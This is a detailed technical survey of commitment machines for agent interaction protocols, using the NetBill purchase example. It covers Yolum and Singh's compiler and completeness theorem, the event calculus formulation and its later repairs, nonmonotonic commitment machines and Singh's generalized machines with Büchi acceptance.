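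Adding the meaning *request ∧ offer* is not enough to fix this, because the same clash returns when the customer accepts, so every later meaning would also need a version that includes *request*. Singh later kept *request* in the meaning that follows the quote, but *request* is final, so the condition on F makes every later meaning that includes it final too. The cleaner fix is for a quote to make *request* false again, as in the version that Winikoff and colleagues describe. The 2001 machine cannot do this because its effects only add information, and adding "not request" to *request* gives a contradiction.

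### The completeness theorem

Yolum and Singh knew that their compiler could drop steps for this reason, and they looked for a condition under which it loses nothing important. The compiled machine is designed to leave out runs that pass through needlessly weak meanings, so they first needed ways to compare runs.

One run is *semantically superior* to another if it has the same messages in the same order and each of its meanings entails the corresponding meaning in the other run. The semantically strongest run for a sequence of messages is superior to all the others for that sequence.

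Two runs are *endpoint equivalent* if they start in equivalent meanings and end in equivalent meanings, even if they differ in length and in everything in between. For instance, payment followed by receipt is endpoint equivalent to receipt followed by payment, since both lead from meaning 5 to meaning 8. Neither run is semantically superior to the other, because their messages come in different orders.

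Yolum and Singh call a commitment machine *complete* if, for every set of meanings in M, some meaning in M entails them all, and the same is true of F. The theorem is that, for every run a complete machine generates from "true", the compiled machine has a run that is semantically strongest for its own messages and never has the same meaning twice in a row.

The proof first replaces each meaning in the given run with the strongest one that the messages so far could have produced. It then deletes every message that leaves the meaning unchanged, which may shorten the run but preserves its endpoints. Each remaining step leads to the strongest available meaning, as restriction 2 requires, and adds something new, as restriction 1 requires, so the compiled machine has all of these steps.

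The first stage wrongly assumes that a complete machine always has a strongest meaning for an action to lead to. Completeness guarantees a meaning that entails all the available ones, but the action may not be able to reach it. For example, a machine for a shop counter could have the meanings "true", *goods*, *pay* and *goods ∧ pay ∧ receipt*, all final except "true", and a single action, a swap, whose effect is *goods ∧ pay*. This machine is complete because the last meaning entails all the others. From "true", the swap can lead to *goods* or to *pay*, and neither entails the other. The only meaning that entails both also requires a receipt, which the swap does not provide. The theorem is therefore false as stated, because the compiled machine has no transition out of its start state, although the commitment machine generates a run from "true" to *goods*.

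The technical report closes this gap with a stricter condition. A machine is *conjunctive* if M and F each contain, up to logical equivalence, the conjunction of any set of their members. If several meanings follow from an action, their conjunction does too, so the action has a strongest meaning that it can reach. The proof requires only that such a meaning exist for each combination of current meaning and action. Singh later made this weaker condition, *coherence*, the official requirement.

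NetBill does not meet even the original condition. Completeness requires one meaning that entails all eight, including *request*. Meaning 2 is the only one in the table that entails *request*, and it entails nothing else except "true". F fails in the same way, since no final meaning entails *request*, *offer* and the completed sale together. The theorem therefore does not cover the example in the paper that introduced it. In practice, this failure appears as the missing step from request to quote.

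Closing M under conjunction is not an easy way to obtain a complete machine for NetBill, though Yolum and Singh suggest it as one. The conjunction of meanings 4 and 5 includes both *goods* and C(m, c, goods), which means that the merchant has delivered the goods and still owes them. Rule 1 ends the commitment when the goods arrive, so no run should reach this meaning. The same problem affects any protocol in which one meaning contains an open commitment and another records that the debtor has kept it, as is the case in nearly every useful protocol.

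The technical report also gives a procedure for enlarging any machine into a conjunctive one, with at most quadratic growth in size. As written, the procedure adds a new meaning only when an action leads from some meaning to no meaning in M, which never happens because M always contains "true" and everything entails "true". The report also leaves blank the proof of the lemma that relates the enlarged machine to the original. The conference paper omits the procedure.

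### Commitments that end in a logic that only adds

The trouble with conjunctions comes from a conflict between the transition rule and the three reasoning rules. As Chopra and Singh (2003) explain in *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines*, classical logic is monotonic, meaning new information never invalidates an old conclusion. But the reasoning rules require old commitments to disappear.

When the merchant sends the goods in meaning 4, the transition rule combines the old meaning with the effect of the action, so the result includes both C(m, c, goods) and *goods*. In classical logic, a conjunction implies each of its parts, so the merchant still owes the goods, however often it sends them.

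Following classical logic here would leave the compiled NetBill machine with only two of its eight transitions, the opening request and the opening quote. After every message from the acceptance onwards, the old meaning would still follow alongside any new one, and neither would entail the other, so restriction 2 would drop the step. The technical report's small example does follow classical logic, because it keeps the whole of *offer* after the customer has accepted, although rule 2 should have ended *promiseGoods*.

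Building rule 1 into the logic as an axiom, so that *goods* entails "not C(m, c, goods)", would be worse, because delivering the goods would then produce a contradiction. Every formula follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the customer has paid.

The three rules work for NetBill when read as instructions for updating a record. An agent adds the effect, deletes the commitments that have ended, and only then draws conclusions. All the NetBill transitions derived above depend on this reading. Determinism and soundness still hold under it, because their proofs don't depend on how meanings change.

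The completeness proof fails because it assumes that the strongest result of an action is at least as strong as the meaning before it. This is only guaranteed if nothing is ever deleted, but the NetBill example requires commitments to end. If the merchant sends the goods straight after a quote, rule 3 ends *promiseGoods*, which leaves *goods ∧ promiseReceipt*. The only meaning in the eight-meaning table that follows from this is "true", which is weaker than *offer*, so restriction 1 forbids the step.

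Yolum and Singh partly acknowledge this in the technical report, which lists monotonic transitions among its simplifications and leaves the alternative to future research. Singh later wrote that the approach "only indirectly models the discharge of a commitment". Chopra and Singh make the change explicit by treating discharge as an action that causes the commitment to be false.

### Running the machine directly

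An agent can also use the commitment machine without compiling it. The agent chooses a final meaning it wants to reach and infers a sequence of actions that leads there from the current meaning. Yolum and Singh use an event calculus planner for this task in their next paper.

The agent does not need to remember how it reached its current situation, since the meaning of that situation contains everything that matters for the next move. If the customer has the goods and owes the payment, the rest of the sale is the same whether or not the merchant sent a quote first. This also lets an agent start in the middle of a protocol when it sees an opportunity, as a merchant does by advertising.

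Explicit meanings also help with combining protocols. One protocol can follow another if the first can end in a meaning that the second also contains. An agent can also leave a protocol temporarily. In meaning 6, for example, the merchant has received a payment order and owes a receipt. It can run a separate protocol with its bank to check that the payment has cleared, then return to meaning 6 and send the receipt. This restores a part of the full NetBill protocol that the six-message version leaves out, without changing the sale itself.

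The drawback is that every agent must run logical inference software during the conversation, which can be slow and makes the agent's program larger. Singh points out that in financial applications, people often want flexibility while designing a protocol, then rigid execution with guaranteed performance. Chopra's master's thesis, also called *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines* (2003), adds that a designer may want to exclude risky or lengthy runs, which is a reason to compile only selected parts of a protocol.

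Chopra's compiler also avoids the search for a strongest meaning. In that version the causal rules for the actions already determine each transition, so the compiler copies the transitions into a finite state machine. The compiled machine can carry out every run that begins in the state where nothing has happened yet, but no others, because a finite state machine has only one start state.

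## The event calculus version and the repair of its faults

Commitments in the 2001 commitment machine must be able to end, but its logic can only add information. In 2002, Yolum and Singh rewrote the approach in the event calculus, a logic in which a statement can hold at one time and stop holding later.

Kowalski and Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986. An *event* is something that happens, such as the merchant sending the goods. A *fluent* is a property that can change over time, such as *goods*, which becomes true when the merchant delivers. Four kinds of statement connect them:

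- Happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, fluent f holds afterwards.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, f no longer holds afterwards.
- HoldsAt(f, t): f is true at t.

A designer writes down what each event initiates and terminates. Given a list of events, anyone can then derive what holds at any time. The main rule for this is

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂).

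The arrow means "if", ¬ means "not", and Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) means that some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f. A fluent that has started therefore persists until an event terminates it. Similar rules cover fluents that hold from the beginning and ensure that a false fluent stays false until an event initiates it.

Without persistence, the designer would have to state separately that a payment does not undo the delivery, that a receipt does not undo the payment, and so on for every pair of event and fluent. Logicians call this the frame problem. The solution here assumes that the listed effects and events are the only ones, as Yolum and Singh state in the 2004 journal version. An agent that has missed a message will therefore draw wrong conclusions and treat them as certain.

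### Commitments as fluents

Yolum and Singh treat a commitment as one more fluent, which messages can initiate and terminate. Three postulates specify how commitments change when event e happens at time t:

1. If C(x, y, p) holds and e initiates p, then e terminates C(x, y, p).
2. If C(x, y, p, q) holds and e initiates p, then e terminates C(x, y, p, q) and initiates C(x, y, q).
3. If C(x, y, p, q) holds and e initiates q, then e terminates C(x, y, p, q).

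These are the discharge, detachment and elimination rules of the commitment machine with times attached. C(m, c, goods) holds before the merchant delivers and does not hold afterwards, so there is no contradiction. The other operations work the same way. For example, a single event can assign a claim by terminating C(x, y, p) and initiating C(x, z, p).

A protocol is then a set of Initiates and Terminates clauses. For NetBill, the 2002 paper keeps the six messages and their effects, and adds three details. A quote terminates *request*, which restores the step from request to quote that the compiled machine had lost. A payment has its effect only if the goods have arrived, and a receipt only if the customer has paid. The clause for the payment is

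Initiates(sendEPO, pay, t) ← HoldsAt(goods, t),

where EPO stands for "electronic payment order".

The event calculus version allows any state that the events produce, with no list of permitted meanings like the one in the triple ⟨M, Δ, F⟩. The customer can therefore accept before seeing a quote, and the merchant can deliver before anyone has accepted. The designer controls flexibility by adding or removing preconditions. A run is complete when no unconditional commitment remains open.

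Suppose the merchant sends the goods unasked, the customer pays, and the merchant sends the receipt.

| Event | What holds afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | goods, C(m, c, pay, receipt) | Delivery also creates the promise of a receipt |
| Payment | goods, pay, C(m, c, receipt) | Postulate 2 |
| Receipt | goods, pay, receipt | Postulate 1 |

The customer never owed the payment in this run. They could have stopped after the first message, with an encrypted file they could not open.

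### Planning a run

An agent can use the same clauses to plan by abduction, reasoning backwards from a goal to a set of events that would bring it about. Yolum and Singh used Murray Shanahan's abductive planner for the event calculus. They compiled the postulates by hand into its Prolog code and gave each fluent a transaction number, so that a payment in one sale could not settle a debt from another.

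They then set the planner a goal: in transaction 51, the merchant has delivered some software and the customer is committed to paying for it. From a start in which nothing held, the planner returned two runs:

- quote, acceptance, goods;
- acceptance, goods.

The runs reach the goal but carry different risks. In the first, the merchant owes the goods as soon as the customer accepts. In the second, the merchant has promised nothing and may not respond to the acceptance. A plan also includes another agent's actions, and finding a plan does not make that agent follow it.

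For the 2004 version, Yolum and Singh changed the goal to a finished sale, with goods, payment and receipt. This time the planner returned three runs, one opening with a quote, one with an acceptance and one with a delivery. The original state machine did not allow any of these opening moves.

An agent can also plan again when its partner does something unexpected. Yolum and Singh add a message that returns the goods, which terminates *goods* and releases the customer from the payment. The sale has failed, but neither agent owes anything and both can stop.

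The planner finds routes to a specified state, regardless of what each agent wants. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* later added the agents' goals to the formalism alongside their commitments.

The first list omits the run in which the merchant delivers and the customer then accepts. Under the three postulates, the customer owes nothing after this run, although one would expect the customer to owe the payment, which is the goal.

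### Promises that fail to take effect

Winikoff and colleagues found this fault and several others by drawing out the states that the NetBill clauses generate. Their states 1 to 6 match the first six meanings of the commitment machine. The rest are as follows, with an asterisk marking each final state (one with no open unconditional commitment).

| State | Messages that lead there | Original rules | Repaired rules |
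|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A full sale | goods, pay, receipt* | Unchanged |
| 8 | Goods | goods, promiseReceipt* | Unchanged |
| 9 | Acceptance | accept* | Unchanged |
| 10 | Quote, payment | pay, C(m, c, receipt), promiseGoods | pay, C(m, c, receipt), C(m, c, goods) |
| 11 | Quote, payment, receipt | pay, receipt, promiseGoods* | pay, receipt, C(m, c, goods) |
| 12 | Goods, receipt | goods, receipt* | Unchanged |
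| 13 | Goods, acceptance | goods, promiseReceipt, accept* | goods, promiseReceipt, C(c, m, pay), which is state 5 |

In states 10, 11 and 12, payment comes before delivery or a receipt comes before payment. The 2002 preconditions were meant to rule out both orderings, but the states still matter because the 2004 version makes preconditions optional and lists the NetBill clauses without them.

In state 10, a customer has received a quote and, perhaps misunderstanding the protocol, pays without first accepting. The payment detaches the promise of a receipt. The promise of the goods stays conditional, because its antecedent is the customer's *commitment* to pay:

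C(m, c, C(c, m, goods, pay), goods).

The customer never made that commitment. After sending the receipt, which leads to state 11, the merchant may stop and keep both the money and the goods. The customer then gets less in return despite having done more than the merchant asked for.

State 13 has the opposite fault. The merchant delivers the goods, and the customer then promises to pay if they arrive. Although the goods have already arrived, the promise stays conditional until the merchant delivers the same goods again, because postulate 2 applies only when an event initiates the antecedent while the commitment is in force.

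The first repair adds two tests, Implied and Subsumes, for whether a condition is as good as met. Implied checks a condition against what already holds:

- A fact is implied if it holds.
- C(x, y, p) is implied if p is implied.
- C(x, y, p, q) is implied if q is implied, or if C(x, y, q) is.

Subsumes makes the same comparison with what the current message brings about. In state 3, the payment initiates *pay*. Since *pay* subsumes C(c, m, goods, pay), the payment satisfies the condition on the merchant's promise, and the merchant now owes the goods unconditionally. This gives the repaired state 10. If the merchant then sends only the receipt, it still owes the goods, so state 11 is no longer final.

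The second repair separates what a message is *meant* to create from what it does create. The designer writes Causes(sendAccept, accept), and general rules derive the actual effect from the situation. When a message is meant to create C(x, y, p, q), there are three cases:

- If q is already implied, the message creates nothing.
- If p is implied and q is not, it creates C(x, y, q).
- If neither is implied, it creates C(x, y, p, q).

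Similarly, an unconditional commitment is created only if its consequent is not yet implied. In state 8 the goods have arrived and the customer has not paid, so an acceptance creates C(c, m, pay), which leads to state 5. In an earlier workshop version, Winikoff and colleagues drew a separate state 13 with the same contents as state 5, and they merged the two for publication.

The repairs also reduce the number of states in the protocol. Under the old rules, a merchant who repeats its quote after the customer has accepted creates *promiseGoods* again, even though the original promise has already become a commitment to deliver the goods. Redundant promises like this one bring the complete NetBill machine to 166 states. Under the new rules it has 16, which are states 1 and 3 to 9, each with and without an open request for a quote.

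In a smaller example, two friends each agree to get an outrageous haircut if the other does. The old rules generate 26 states and allow a run in which one friend accepts four times and the other must get two haircuts. The repaired rules generate six states and never require a second haircut.

### When a payment counts as an acceptance

The Implied rule treats a customer who has paid as if they had promised to pay. This may go too far, since any payment would then count as an acceptance.

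Implied cannot create a debt for a merchant who has promised nothing, because it only helps to satisfy the conditions of the merchant's own promises. So the merchant still owes nothing to a customer who pays before any quote. If the merchant then sends the goods, its promise of a receipt stays conditional under the old rules, even though the payment it depends on has already arrived. Under the new rules, the merchant owes the receipt outright, which is clearly better.

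If the merchant answers the early payment with a quote instead, under the new rules it owes the goods and the receipt as soon as it sends the quote. This is right if the payment was for these goods at this price. However, Winikoff and colleagues simplify *pay* to a proposition with no arguments, so a payment of any amount for anything would count. In the 2002 clauses, *pay* includes the amount but not the item, so a $12 payment for one book could still count as accepting an offer of another book at $12. The transaction numbers in the planner prevent this mismatch, and a practical version of the rule needs something like them.

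Even with the right data, the rule ignores who made a condition true. A landlord might offer to lower the rent if the tenant commits to keeping the flat insured:

C(landlord, tenant, C(tenant, landlord, insured), lower rent).

If the previous tenant's policy is still in force for another week, *insured* holds. Under the rule, the new tenant's commitment then counts as implied, so the landlord owes the lower rent even though the new tenant has promised nothing.

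NetBill avoids this problem because only the customer can pay and no message undoes a payment. In NetBill, the rule amounts to treating the merchant's condition as met once the customer has either promised to pay or paid. The rule is too strong as a general law about commitments, so a designer should use it only where the fact gives the creditor everything the promise would have, and otherwise represent the promise as a separate fluent.

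### Preconditions that don't stop anyone

The payment clause in the 2002 protocol specifies only when a payment has an effect, although it looks like a ban on paying before the goods arrive. If a customer sends a payment order too early, the event happens but the clause does not apply, so *pay* stays false. The merchant then has the customer's credit card details, but the customer infers that nobody has paid.

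To repair this, Winikoff and colleagues distinguish trying to act from acting:

Happens(e, t) ← AgentTry(a, e, t) ∧ Precond(e, p) ∧ HoldsAt(p, t).

Agent a may try to perform e at any time, but e happens only if its precondition p holds. The NetBill preconditions become Precond(sendEPO, goods) and Precond(sendReceipt, pay), and states 10, 11 and 12 become unreachable.

This helps an agent plan its own moves, because a premature payment is no longer among its options. It helps much less when another agent ignores the precondition, because the rules of a protocol cannot stop a program from sending a message, as Winikoff and colleagues accept. If the customer sends the card details anyway, the new rule treats the payment as if it had not happened, and the formal state is as wrong as before. But an observer can now identify the attempt as a violation. Winikoff (2007), in *Implementing Commitment-Based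 Interactions*, gives the recipient a separate plan that reports an error if a message arrives when its precondition is false.

Winikoff and colleagues also suggest replacing preconditions altogether. A commitment requires an agent to bring something about, while a precondition requires it to refrain from something, so one generalised notion might cover both. They write P(x, a) for a *prohibition* on agent x performing action a, and CP(x, a, p) for one that applies while p holds. The precondition on receipts would become

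CP(merchant, sendReceipt, ¬pay).

One advantage they give is that prohibitions can change during a run, whereas preconditions are fixed. Another is that a prohibited action can still happen and have its normal effects, so a premature payment would appear in the record as both a payment and a breach. This would solve the problem that AgentTry leaves open.

Yolum and Singh's 2004 version already contains a slightly different kind of prohibition. If x prohibits y from bringing about p, y becomes committed to x that p will never hold. A client can use this to forbid a merchant to send advertisements, and can lift the ban later by releasing the merchant. The notation P(x, a) doesn't include a creditor, so it doesn't specify who could waive the rule. The version with a creditor seems preferable for an open system, because a customer who trusts the merchant could then agree to a different order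 of steps. Neither paper rewrites NetBill with prohibitions. Other researchers have kept ordering constraints as separate rules alongside the commitments.

### Final states that nobody wanted

Yolum and Singh tested their protocol by searching for runs that end well. This method can show that a good outcome is possible but cannot detect runs that end badly.

Winikoff and colleagues show the danger by deleting the clause that makes a delivery create the promise of a receipt. A designer could easily leave it out, because in the standard six-message sale the quote has already created that promise. A planner would still find successful sales. But a regular customer might skip the quote and open with an acceptance. The merchant then delivers, the customer pays, and no commitment remains open. The run is complete, although the customer has no receipt and therefore no decryption key.

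The proposed remedy changes the method so that the designer labels final states as good, bad or neutral and checks that no run can reach a bad one. A state is good if at least one agent wants it and none objects, and bad if any agent objects. The designer can state the labels as conditions, for example that every final state with *pay* but not *receipt* is bad.

Under the original rules, state 7 is good, and states 8, 11, 12 and 13 are bad. States 1, 2, 3 and 9 are neutral because neither side has yet given anything up. The repairs turn states 11 and 13 into states with open debts, and enforcing preconditions removes states 10, 11 and 12.

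State 8 remains after all these changes. In it, the merchant has delivered the goods without being asked and nobody owes anything, as in a free trial. Winikoff and colleagues note that a merchant whose goods are cheap to copy may not mind this. The labels therefore depend on what the parties want, so a designer who doesn't know the merchant can't assign them in advance.

When the designer finds a bad final state, they can add a commitment so that the state is no longer final, or a precondition so that no run reaches it. Warning the agents isn't enough, because the agent that suffers from a bad state may not be the one whose action leads to it.

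In *Designing Commitment-Based Agent Interactions*, Winikoff makes this check the last step of a design process and uses it to catch an error. In the example, an organiser arranges a meeting with two participants and books a room from a venue manager. Each participant commits to attending if the organiser confirms the meeting. The generated state machine contains a final state in which the organiser has booked and paid for the room but no meeting takes place, because nobody committed to confirming it. Winikoff offers two fixes. The participants can commit to attending if the room is booked, or paying can commit the organiser to confirming.

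A last difficulty is that a final state permits the run to end but does not require it to. After sending a quote, a merchant could decide that the conversation is over and delete its records. The customer can still accept, and the merchant then owes goods under an offer it has no record of. In Winikoff's 2007 implementation, an agent proposes to finish only once the goods, the payment and the receipt have all been sent. That protects sales in progress, but the merchant waits indefinitely on every unanswered quote. An expiry date on the offer would deal with both problems, though it requires commitments that refer to time.

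### Simpler rules and later versions

Winikoff (2006) restated the repaired rules more simply, and the 2007 paper builds them into a small agent programming language. Whenever an agent adds a fact or a commitment to its beliefs, a function tidies up everything it holds:

- It deletes C(x, y, p) if p is implied.
- It deletes C(x, y, p, q) if q is implied.
- Otherwise, if p is implied, it replaces C(x, y, p, q) with C(x, y, q).
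- Otherwise, if C(x, y, q) is implied, it deletes C(x, y, p, q) as redundant.

The function depends only on what is true now, not on an event that made it true, which removes the cause of the fault in state 13. It also makes explicit the record updates that were implicit in the 2001 machine. A conditional commitment deleted as redundant still counts as implied, so the agent loses no information.

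With these rules, Winikoff proves that two actions have the same combined effect in either order if neither directly deletes anything and the agents can perform both. The 2002 NetBill quote fails this condition because it deletes *request*. A request followed by a quote leaves only the offer, while a quote followed by a request leaves both the offer and the request. The 2007 version drops the deletion, so the result covers all six messages.

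Other work has extended the event calculus itself. *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, by Chesani, Mello and colleagues, builds on Yolum and Singh's operations to track the status of commitments while a system runs. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* gives new axioms that can handle data and measured time. Such data can distinguish one payment from another, which is necessary for the Implied rule to be safe.

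Winikoff complained in 2007 that nearly all agent programming languages supported interaction only through sending messages. He tried out the repaired rules in an existing language, 3APL, by adding them to the NetBill program by hand. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025) cite the same lack of support. Their system, Azorus, includes a compiler that lets programmers use commitments directly in plans written in Jason, another agent language.

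## Machines for exceptions and for protocols that never end

The repaired event calculus rules describe a sale that follows one of its expected courses and then ends. But goods sometimes arrive broken, and a customer with a standing account may never send a last message. The nonmonotonic commitment machine (2003) generalises the commitment machine to handle rules with exceptions, and the generalized commitment machine (2007) generalises it to handle protocols that need not end.

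### A rule with an exception

Chopra and Singh start from the familiar rule that a customer who has received goods must pay for them and may not return them. But if the goods are damaged, the customer may return them and then cancel the commitment to pay.

Classical logic handles exceptions badly. If a designer writes "returning goods never cancels the debt" and later adds "returning damaged goods cancels the debt", the two statements contradict each other when a customer returns a damaged item. The designer has to rewrite the first statement to exclude damaged goods, then rewrite it again for late deliveries, wrong sizes and every other exception.

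The 2001 commitment machine cannot express even the rewritten rule. Each of its actions has one fixed effect, so returning goods has the same effect whether or not they are damaged. Its three reasoning rules end a commitment only when a condition comes true, so a debtor cannot cancel one.

### Causal logic in one rule

In nonmonotonic reasoning, an agent can draw a conclusion from what it knows and withdraw it when it learns more. Chopra and Singh use causal logic for this. Its rules have the form F ⇐ G, which Sergot and Craven, in *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+*, read as "if G, then F has a cause". G need not be the cause itself. For example, if one switch lights two bulbs, then whenever the first bulb is lit, the second has a cause to be lit, but that cause is the switch rather than the first bulb.

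Causal logic requires every fact to have a cause. To test a possible situation, one lists the conclusion F of every rule whose condition G is true in that situation. The situation is a model of the rules if it is the only one that satisfies all the listed conclusions.

Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues, in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, illustrate the test with a theory that has a single rule. If *copies* is the number of copies a customer orders, the rule becomes

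copies = 1 ⇐ copies = 1.

This rule works as a default, even though it looks empty. If the number of copies is 1, the rule applies and the list contains "copies = 1", which only the situation with one copy satisfies. If the number is 3, the rule does not apply and the list is empty. Every situation satisfies an empty list, so nothing explains why the number is 3. The only model is therefore the one with a single copy.

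Suppose the customer then asks for two copies, which adds the rule copies = 2 ⇐ true. In the situation with two copies, only the new rule applies, and no other situation satisfies it. In the situation with one copy, both rules apply, and no situation satisfies both. An agent that had concluded "one copy" now concludes "two copies", even though the default is still in place.

Designers can add exceptions later in the same way, without changing the original rule. Sergot and Craven prove that a default with a separate rule for its exception is equivalent to a longer default that itself excludes the exception. In the event calculus, facts already persist by default, and a designer could handle damaged goods with one extra clause that terminates the debt. Causal logic is more general, because any statement can be a default.

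### Damaged goods in NetBill

A nonmonotonic commitment machine is a set of causal rules in two parts. One part covers the operations on commitments and is the same for every protocol. The other specifies what each message does. For example, sending the goods causes the merchant to discharge its commitment to deliver them. Agents are free to send a message or not, but an operation on a commitment happens only if something causes it, so by default no commitment is canceled.

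Chopra and Singh add three rules for damaged goods:

- Sending the goods may cause them to be damaged.
- The situation is normal by default, and damage makes it abnormal.
- If the customer owes the payment and returns the goods in an abnormal situation, this cancels C(c, m, pay).

They loaded the rules into the Causal Calculator, a program that searches for runs. They asked it for a run of at most three steps that starts with nothing and ends with the goods returned. It found this one:

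| Message | Effect on commitments | Commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Creates the customer's conditional promise to pay | C(c, m, goods, pay) |
| Goods, which arrive damaged | Detaches that promise and creates the promise of a receipt | C(c, m, pay), C(m, c, pay, receipt) |
| Return | Cancels the debt | C(m, c, pay, receipt) |

If the goods had been sound, the customer would still owe the money after returning them. The customer cannot carry out this plan at will, because it depends on the goods arriving broken.

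These rules set a default for the cancellation but not for the condition of the goods. A delivery may or may not cause damage, so an agent that knows only that the customer has returned the goods cannot infer whether the debt still stands. But Chopra and Singh want the general rule to apply whenever there is no information about damage. A designer can achieve this by dropping the "may cause" rule and recording damage only when someone reports it, so that the goods count as undamaged until then.

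Designers can also adapt a protocol to a particular market by adding rules. *Contextualizing Commitment Protocols* (Chopra and Singh, 2006) gives the examples of rules that allow payment reminders or refunds for returned goods. North Carolina State University's *Protocols Specified in the Causal Language, C+* provides a purchase protocol and some financial protocols for use with the Causal Calculator.

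Chopra and Singh concede that a specification under this approach may become hard to manage as the number of rules grows, and that they could not satisfactorily prove their NetBill rules correct and complete.

### Accepting a run that never ends

All the machines so far accept or reject a run by the state in which it stops. This does not suit a long-term relationship, such as membership of an organisation, in which the parties keep sending and answering messages. Singh compares such a relationship to an operating system, which is not meant to terminate.

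Singh's generalized machine therefore uses infinite runs and accepts them under the same condition as a *Büchi automaton*. A Büchi automaton has states and transitions like a finite state machine, with some states marked as good. It accepts an infinite run if the run visits at least one good state infinitely often.

To turn NetBill into a Büchi automaton, Singh makes the receipt lead back to the start, where the next sale begins. The customer's rejection of a quote also leads back to the start. The only good state is the one in which the customer has paid and the merchant owes the receipt. A run of endless sales passes through this state again and again, so the automaton accepts it. If the customer requests quotes and rejects them for ever, the run never reaches the good state, and the automaton does not accept it.

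Singh suggests a simple general test in which a state is good if no commitments are pending in it. In this protocol, the test would exclude the state that Singh marks as good, because a receipt is still pending there. It would also count the start state as good, since nothing is pending there, so a run of endless rejections that keeps returning to the start would count as a success. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as success in each protocol.

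The acceptance condition also sets no limit on the number of rejections between one sale and the next. The automaton accepts a run with a million rejections between two sales, so an observer can never identify a moment when the condition failed.

Runs that end still fit this model. After the last message, the machine moves to an artificial good state and stays there for ever.

### The generalized machine

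A generalized commitment machine has five parts, written ⟨S, A, s₀, Δ, G⟩:

- S is a finite set of states. Each is a logical formula, no two are equivalent, and none is "false".
- A is a finite set of actions.
- s₀ is the start state.
- Δ is an *action theory*, which specifies what each action does in each situation.
- G is the set of good states. Any state in S that entails a good state must also be good.

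The main change from the 2001 machine is the action theory, which now allows an action to have different effects in different states. It consists of statements of the form p —a→ q, which means that performing a where p holds results in q. If q is "false", a is impossible where p holds. Four rules govern these statements. In the last one, α is a basic proposition or the negation of one.

| Rule | Content |
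|---|---|
| Consequence | If p —a→ q, then a leads to q from anything that entails p, and a leads from p to anything that q entails. |
| Conjunction | If p —a→ q and p —a→ r, then p —a→ q ∧ r. |
| Consistency | p —a→ q and p —a→ ¬q are never both true. |
| Inertia | If p —a→ q and q does not entail ¬α, then p ∧ α —a→ q ∧ α. |

Suppose a customer has the goods and has not paid, so that *goods* ∧ ¬*pay* holds. After the customer pays, *goods* ∧ *pay* holds, because the payment makes *pay* true and *goods* persists by inertia.

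Two of the rules are too strong if read literally. The consistency rule can apply only to possible actions, because an impossible action leads to "false", from which everything follows. Inertia has to start from an action's full effect. Otherwise, one could use the consequence rule to weaken the effect of a payment from *pay* to "true". Since "true" does not rule out ¬*pay*, one could then conclude by inertia that a customer who has just paid has not paid. Singh treats inertia as convenient but optional, and leaves the inferences to an existing formalism such as causal logic or the event calculus.

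The consequence rule also makes exceptions awkward again. A statement about customers who owe money also applies to customers who owe money for damaged goods, so its condition has to exclude damage explicitly. Singh accepts this because a specification that lists its conditions makes the resulting automaton easier to verify.

### Keeping only the strongest state

Under the consequence rule, one action can lead from a state to several possible next states, some of which record less than the rest, so the machine is nondeterministic. A script in a web browser needs a deterministic machine, which has at most one transition for each state and action.

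Every nondeterministic finite state machine has a deterministic equivalent, but some nondeterministic Büchi automata do not. One such automaton accepts a run exactly when the customer rejects only finitely many quotes. It can guess that a certain rejection was the last and fail if another follows. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot do this, because the messages so far never determine whether another rejection will come. Any Büchi automaton can be converted to a deterministic Müller automaton, which has a richer acceptance condition, but Singh objects that the conversion increases the number of states at least exponentially and produces states with no intuitive meaning.

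Singh's compiler keeps the original states and uses their meanings to choose the transitions. Like the 2001 compiler, it adds a transition only to the strongest state an action can lead to, and none if there is no strongest one.

The 2001 compiler also banned any transition from one state to another that the first already entails. Singh drops this ban, which would exclude loops such as a return to a start state that records nothing. The result is still deterministic and sound, for the same reasons as before.

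In Singh's example, p and q stand for two relationships within an organisation. State 1 is p ∨ q, meaning that at least one of them holds, and state 2 is p ∧ q, which is good. Action a leads from state 1 to state 2. Action b either stays in state 2 or leads back to state 1. Singh draws this as an automaton accepting the sequences that begin with a and never have two a's in a row.

The compiled automaton moves from state 1 to state 2 only on action a, and then stays in state 2 whichever action follows. It accepts every sequence that begins with a, including an endless series of a's. Singh nevertheless considers the two automata equivalent in practice, given what their states mean.

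Singh mistakenly calls the drawn automaton a famous case with no deterministic equivalent. A deterministic automaton for the same sequences needs only three states: the start, "the last action was a" and "the last action was b".

The drawing also leaves out moves that the commitment machine allows. Action a leads to p ∧ q whenever p ∨ q holds, including when p ∧ q already holds, so a is possible in state 2. The step from state 2 back to state 1 by b only describes the same outcome less fully, because p ∧ q entails p ∨ q. Once these inferences are included, the commitment machine and the compiled automaton accept the same sequences of actions.

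This equivalence depends on b leaving both relationships in place. In Singh's story, b "can weaken" the relationship. If b could end one of the two, it would not guarantee p ∧ q, and the designer would have to remove that guarantee from the action theory. Otherwise the compiled automaton would record a relationship that may no longer exist.

### Coherence and its repair

The compiler omits an action from any state where the action has no strongest result, meaning a result that entails all the others. A machine is *coherent* if every action that can lead from a state to anything in S has a strongest result there.

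Singh proves a completeness theorem for coherent machines. For any run that the commitment machine generates from its start state, the compiled automaton has a run with the same actions in the same order, in which each state is at least as strong as the corresponding state in the original run. The original run visits good states infinitely often, and any state that entails a good state is also good, so the automaton's run visits good states infinitely often too. Since there are finitely many good states, at least one recurs forever, and the automaton accepts the run.

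Under the theorem, runs that pass through weaker states may disappear as long as a stronger run replaces them, so the set of runs may change.

Singh also gives an algorithm for making a machine coherent. In the shop counter example, a single swap exchanges the goods and the payment. If S contains only "true", *goods* and *pay*, the swap has no strongest result. By the conjunction rule, the swap also results in *goods* ∧ *pay*, which the designer has not included in S, so the algorithm adds it.

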